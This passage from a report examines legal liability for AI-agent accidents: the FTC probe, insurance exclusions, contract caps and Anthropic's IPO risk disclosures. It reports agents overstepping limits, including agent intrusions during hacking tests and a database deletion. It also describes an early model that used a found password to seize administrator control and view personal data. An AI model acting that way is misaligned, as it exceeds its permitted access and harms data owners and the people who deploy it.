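The FTC opened an industry-wide investigation in September 2026. A senior official told Reuters that the agency would demand information and compel testimony from executives at developers including OpenAI and Anthropic, and from METR, a research group that tests AI models (BNN Bloomberg, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). The official said that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had been worried about the companies before the Hugging Face intrusion, but that the intrusion had made the matter more urgent. The news came a day after technology leaders signed a voluntary accord at the White House (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026).

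The investigation cannot have caused the changes OpenAI and Anthropic made in July and August unless the companies expected it, but it could affect what they do next. The FTC can demand internal messages about why a company skipped a precaution, whereas a victim might get them only after filing a lawsuit and surviving a motion to dismiss. However, consumer protection law may fit these accidents poorly, because most victims so far have been businesses and public agencies whose systems were reached during the developers' own tests.

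### Whether liability explains the changes

The companies mostly acted too quickly for a court to have forced them.

| Company | What came first | First change made or announced | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, parental controls | Raine lawsuit, August 26, 2025 | September 2, 2025 | 7 days |
| Character.AI | Ruling in Garcia's case, May 2025 | October 29, 2025 | 5 months |
| Railway | Database deletion, April 24, 2026 | April 28, 2026 | 4 days |
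| OpenAI, hacking tests | Internal security alert, July 19, 2026 | July 19, 2026 | Same day |
| Anthropic, hacking tests | OpenAI's disclosure, July 21, 2026 | July 23, 2026 | 2 days |
| Anthropic, web tests | False tip, July 18, 2026 | October 9, 2026 | 83 days |

Expected liability could still have influenced the companies. A manager who learns of a serious accident may stop the tests because another accident would be much harder to defend in court. But concerns about newspapers, customers, regulators and the company's own systems were also reasons to stop. The chatbot cases offer somewhat better evidence that liability mattered, because parents had sued over the harm that the new restrictions addressed, although Character.AI pointed to regulators as a reason for its restrictions.

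No company in these cases is known to have attributed a change to AB 316. OpenAI, Anthropic and Railway published accounts of their new safeguards soon after the agent incidents, and none mentioned that law or the risk of being sued. The omission is only weak evidence that liability played no part. A company that said it was adding monitors to avoid paying damages would invite victims to ask why it had not added them earlier, and lawyers would probably remove such a sentence before publication.

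The companies' conduct before the accidents is more informative. AB 316 had been in force since January 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco. Ordinary negligence law also applied to them. Yet OpenAI did not use its existing monitors on a dangerous test, and Anthropic did not check whether its partner's environment was really offline. These precautions would have been less disruptive than the pauses that followed. The threat of liability, with or without the autonomy defense, had not been enough to make either company take them. It may have prevented other accidents, but those would not appear in incident reports.

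One possible reason is that the companies did not see these tests as deployments that could injure strangers. Anthropic wrote that a test containing only fictional targets may seem low-risk because nothing in it is real. A company that believed this would put the chance of an accident near zero, so barring a defense would hardly change its calculation. Once OpenAI had published its account, other developers could no longer reasonably believe this. Anthropic found its own incidents because it read about someone else's, so a rule requiring developers to report such accidents promptly might have led it to look sooner.

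The pauses also interrupted safety work. For several weeks, Anthropic's outside partners could not run hacking tests on its unreleased models. The intrusions had happened while the companies were testing how dangerous their models were. Liability for accidents during such tests would give developers one more reason not to look for dangers, unless they also had to pay for harm from models they released untested.

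## Insurance, contracts and securities filings

OpenAI, Anthropic and Railway had little reason to discuss the cost of a lawsuit when they explained the 2026 accidents to the public. Insurers and the companies' lawyers have to deal with that cost, so their documents are evidence of how much liability a firm expects and who ultimately bears it.

### How an insurance policy can require precautions

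An insurer that pays a company's damages removes the company's financial reason to be careful, unless the policy restores that reason. In the earlier example of an agent holding 100 clinics' records, a company that always had to pay for the harm would choose testing plus human approval of deletions.

If the company is strictly liable and fully insured, and the insurer can see which precautions it takes, the insurer charges a premium equal to the remaining expected harm, leaving aside its own costs and profit. Each option then costs the company the same in total as it would without insurance, so it still chooses testing and approval.

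If the insurer charges every such company $500,000 regardless of precautions, testing only adds to the company's costs, so the company doesn't test. The insurer then expects to pay out $1 million a year and has to raise the premium to match. The higher premium might persuade the company not to run the agent, but it still gives the company no reason to test.

A deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays, restores the incentive only if it is very large. With a $1 million deductible and a 10 percent chance of an accident, a company without precautions expects to pay $100,000 a year on top of the premium, which is less than the $200,000 cost of testing. Testing becomes worthwhile when the deductible passes $4 million, and approval when it passes $7.5 million. The thresholds were the same for a company with few assets, because in both cases somebody else pays the rest of the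 loss.

Policy conditions can do more. An insurer might refuse to pay for any deletion that a human did not approve. It could then check the logs once, after an accident, instead of inspecting the company every month. But if the company breaks the condition and has few assets, the clinics may get nothing.

Insurers could also pass on the effect of a change in the law through their premiums. In an earlier example, a ban on the separate-actor argument lowered a company's chance of escaping liability from 28 to 20 percent. Before the ban, approval would save the insurer an expected $288,000 a year, so a fair discount could not cover approval's $300,000 cost. After the ban, the expected saving would rise to $320,000, enough for a fair discount to cover that cost. But an insurer would need a long claims history to price such a small change, and AI agents are too new to have one.

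Lawyers who advise insurers have paid more attention to new rights to sue. For example, *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk* (Law360, 2026) suggests that underwriters, who decide what an insurer covers and at what price, consider adding terms specific to AI. One of its examples is a Florida bill that would let minors and their guardians sue over companion chatbots for up to $10,000 per violation. California's AB 316 creates no new right to sue, so it gives underwriters less reason to change their prices.

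### The exclusions of 2026

Insurers have more often removed cover for AI than sold it with conditions. The law firm Fenwick says ordinary policies used to cover AI without mentioning it. A cyber policy could pay for a data breach that involved an AI system, and a technology errors and omissions policy could pay when software failed. Insurers now want policies to address AI explicitly, sometimes by covering it but more often by excluding it.

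The Insurance Services Office, a Verisk unit that drafts standard policy forms, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' association Big "I", describes the broadest one, which removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (a category that includes defamation) from the general liability policies that businesses commonly carry. A narrower form excludes only personal and advertising injury. A separate form, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for injuries and property damage from products and completed work when the harm arises out of generative AI.

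The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning model, trained on data, that can create content or responses, including code. A coding agent fits that definition. The products form makes no exception for agents that a company has tested or that ask for approval, so a developer loses the same coverage whether or not it takes these precautions.

An insurance exclusion gives a company that can pay its own damages a stronger incentive to take care, because the company then bears the whole loss. A company that cannot pay already had little reason to take precautions, and the exclusion also leaves its victims with no policy to collect from.

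Insurers seem to be using the new forms. *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*, from an Australian insurance news service, reports that commercial insurers have gone from "discussing to implementing" AI exclusions. *What construction companies should know*, from the insurance broker Gallagher, finds that the broadest exclusion is beginning to appear on construction firms' policies. Neither source gives the share of policies affected. Even so, excluding a risk is firmer evidence of concern than a statement is, because the insurer gives up the premium it could have charged to cover that risk.

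The exclusions also let insurers make the argument that AB 316 forbids, in a separate lawsuit over coverage. When a company that owes a victim damages asks its insurer to pay, the insurer has a strong incentive to argue that the harm arose out of AI. AB 316 would not stop the insurer, since it did not build or use the agent. Nor would the insurer need to show that the agent acted independently, because the exclusion also applies to supervised AI.

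In the database case, the general liability policy would probably not have paid, because standard policies do not treat electronic data as tangible property. The payroll company would turn to a cyber or errors and omissions policy. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) reports that insurers are debating whether an autonomous AI fits the usual definition of a cyber attacker. An agent that the company itself installed and gave access to its server does not closely resemble one. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) raises the same problem with the deletion of PocketOS's database. The insurance lawyer David Halbreich, interviewed in *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (Zorz, 2026), describes further gaps, including vendor outages and models that fail over time.

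The clinic might have its own cyber policy. If its insurer pays the $100,000, the insurer can usually take over the clinic's claim and sue whichever company was careless. The payroll company and the developer would then face an opponent with more money and patience for a lawsuit than the clinic has.

### What customers agree to

Developers' standard contracts limit what a customer can recover. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, summarizes Anthropic's commercial contract in *Limitation of Liability Cap*. Neither side is liable for indirect losses such as lost profits or lost data, and total liability is capped at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. ConductAtlas calls such provisions common and reports them at 285 of 352 platforms. Provisions this widespread are ordinary practice for online services and unlikely to be a response to AB 316.

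Anthropic's consumer terms cap its liability at the greater of 12 months' fees or $100, according to ConductAtlas. The terms cover individual subscriptions, including use of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. If an employee of the payroll company ran Claude Code on a $20-a-month personal plan, a claim under those terms would be worth at most $240.

The contracts also include warnings about autonomous actions. In a passage that ConductAtlas quotes from terms updated in May 2026, Anthropic tells customers that "Actions may not be error free or operate as you intended" and that they should not rely on an action without independently confirming its accuracy. A customer can check a draft email after the agent writes it but has to check a deletion before it happens, so following the clause would mean requiring human approval for deletions. The clause does not itself require that approval, and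 it costs the developer far less than building an agent that always asks.

Anthropic makes users responsible for all activity under their accounts. ConductAtlas reads the consumer terms as leaving users fully responsible for what Claude does when it operates other software, but cautions that product liability and consumer law may limit this, especially in the EU. The EU's product liability directive bars manufacturers from limiting by contract what they owe an injured person.

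Some of a deployer's duties come from its own regulators. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) describes a version of Claude for financial advisers. Anthropic says a human must still approve investment recommendations and messages to clients, and it recommends a plan with audit logs that help advisers keep records. The "Reasonable Agent" proposal would require these precautions, but here the reason for them is more likely the rules on financial advice than tort law.

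### The database case after the contract

Suppose the clinic sues in California, neither company may blame the agent, and the jury divides the fault so that the payroll company owes $70,000 and the developer $30,000. The payroll company pays the developer $6,000 a year for the agent, under a contract that caps liability at 12 months of fees.

The payroll company can sue the developer for selling a faulty agent, but it can recover at most $6,000. It may recover nothing if a judge regards its payment to the clinic as an indirect loss. AB 316 may stop the developer from arguing in this second lawsuit that the agent acted on its own, but the developer doesn't need that argument because it can rely on the $6,000 cap, and the statute preserves other defenses.

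Many software contracts also contain an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover claims against the other. If the payroll company promised to cover claims arising from its use of the agent, it has to reimburse the developer's $30,000 and so bears the whole $100,000, even though the law denied the autonomy defense to both companies.

Whether this leads to too little care depends on what customers know. The password block in the product liability example cost the developer $300,000 a year and prevented $1,800 of expected losses at each of 1,000 customers. If contracts leave these losses with the customers, the block saves the developer nothing in damages. But each customer should be willing to pay up to $1,800 a year for it, and the developer could cover its cost by charging them $300 each. The developer would still build the block if customers knew about the flaw and could tell that the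 block worked, but a payroll company that has never heard of the flaw won't pay extra to have it fixed.

A contract between the companies cannot reduce what they owe the clinic, because the clinic never agreed to it. Anthropic's consumer cap covers liability to the customer "or any third party under these terms", but the clinic's claim arises under tort law. An indemnity only changes who pays afterward, and it is worth no more than the assets of the company that gave it. If the payroll company goes bankrupt, the developer still owes its $30,000 and has nobody to collect it from. A developer therefore still has some reason to protect strangers, especially when its customers are small.

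The developer could ask those customers to carry insurance, but a policy with the new exclusion may not pay for the accidents the developer is worried about. Gallagher warns construction companies that the exclusion can put them in breach of contracts and affect whether they qualify to bid for work. A builder might respond by no longer using generative AI on the project or by paying for separate cover. Either response would affect the builder's activity level without involving any testing.

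Anthropic has argued for less protection for developers in public law than it gives itself in its contracts. In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) argued that following federal AI rules should not give a developer immunity, a safe harbor or a presumption against liability under state law. The two positions are compatible because a customer can compare terms, buy from someone else or ask for a higher cap, whereas immunity would also bind the clinic, which had no such choice.

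### Companies on who should pay

Large companies disagree about how much of the cost of AI-enabled attacks developers should bear. InternetUA's *Компанії сперечаються, хто має платити за збитки від AI-атак* (2026) reports a discussion at the Reuters NEXT conference in New York about hackers who use AI. The chief executive of Kraft Heinz wanted model developers to take more responsibility but did not say who should compensate victims. A UPS executive stressed that companies must also protect the data they collect. Google's representative compared the question to whether computer makers should answer for crimes people commit with their machines.

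Google's comparison is reasonable for a hacker who deliberately misuses a model, but the database case involves no criminal. Google and Kraft Heinz each took the position that would save it money. The remarks of three executives on a stage are also weak evidence of what thousands of other deployers think, and none of the three described a contract or safeguard that their company had changed.

At the Reuters event where he compared agents to tools, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson also asked whether an innocent user should be held responsible for a result that nobody foresaw, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects the administration's reliance on liability to lead to more conflicts over who pays.

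### What Anthropic told investors

On October 26, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company needs before it can sell shares to the public. Ortutay's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) reports that risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Anthropic warns that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".

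Almazora reports that Anthropic expects it could face claims for product liability, negligence, failure to warn and violations of consumer protection law. The claims could arise from what its models say, what its agents do or how customers use them. Anthropic also says that whether AI is a product or a service is an open question, and that the answer could affect how much the company owes.

Reuters had seen a draft a month earlier. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) described the possible legal risk as vast and unknown. According to the Free Press Journal, Anthropic told investors that the liability caps in its contracts might not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over autonomous agents. Anthropic was also unsure whether the law would treat AI systems like online platforms, and when an agent's action binds the organization that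 deployed it.

The Free Press Journal's list of open questions does not include whether a developer can blame the agent. That fits the California committee's view that the defense was mostly theoretical, although a newspaper's summary is weak evidence of what worried Anthropic's lawyers. Risk factors are also a poor guide to how likely a company thinks a lawsuit is. Lawyers list risks generously because investors can sue over a serious risk that a prospectus leaves out, and nobody sues over a listed risk that never materializes. The concern was at least topical, since OpenAI was already facing a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026), published the same day.

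These warnings could become evidence in a negligence case. Anthropic acknowledged in the draft that an agent with deep access to a customer's systems might delete data or make payments that are hard to reverse. The public filing describes an early model that kept working on a test it could not complete. The model found a stored password, used it to take administrator control of an outside system, collected more passwords and viewed someone's personal data.

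If the developer in the database case had published the same things before the deletion, its engineer could hardly testify that nobody expected an agent to use a stray password. The developer could still reply that a general warning to investors is different from knowing about a flaw in the version it sold. A jury might accept this reply if the developer had fixed the earlier problem and tested the fix. Securities law makes it harder for a public company to argue that the harm was unforeseeable than for a private start-up that has published nothing.

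In addition to the pauses that followed the intrusions, the filing reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next major model by more than a month. It did this to protect its models and other intellectual property from theft, so liability to third parties does not explain the delay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic may delay or withhold a model that needs more testing, and that the company warns this could hurt its competitive position. A developer that weighs testing against liability therefore has to count lost sales as well as the cost of the tests.

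Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, leaving the company to pay part of it, and that the company has given indemnities with no cap. An indemnity against copyright claims would not help the payroll company, whose problem is a deleted database.

Anthropic warns that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophe. Zeballos-Roig, in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, adds that the company's current policies may not provide enough cover. This is a problem for proposals, such as Gabriel Weil's, that would require more insurance for more dangerous models, because developers cannot buy cover that insurers do not sell. A requirement could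 still be useful up to the amount insurers will cover, because an insurer with $500 million at risk would want to know before a hacking test whether anyone had checked that the test environment was offline.
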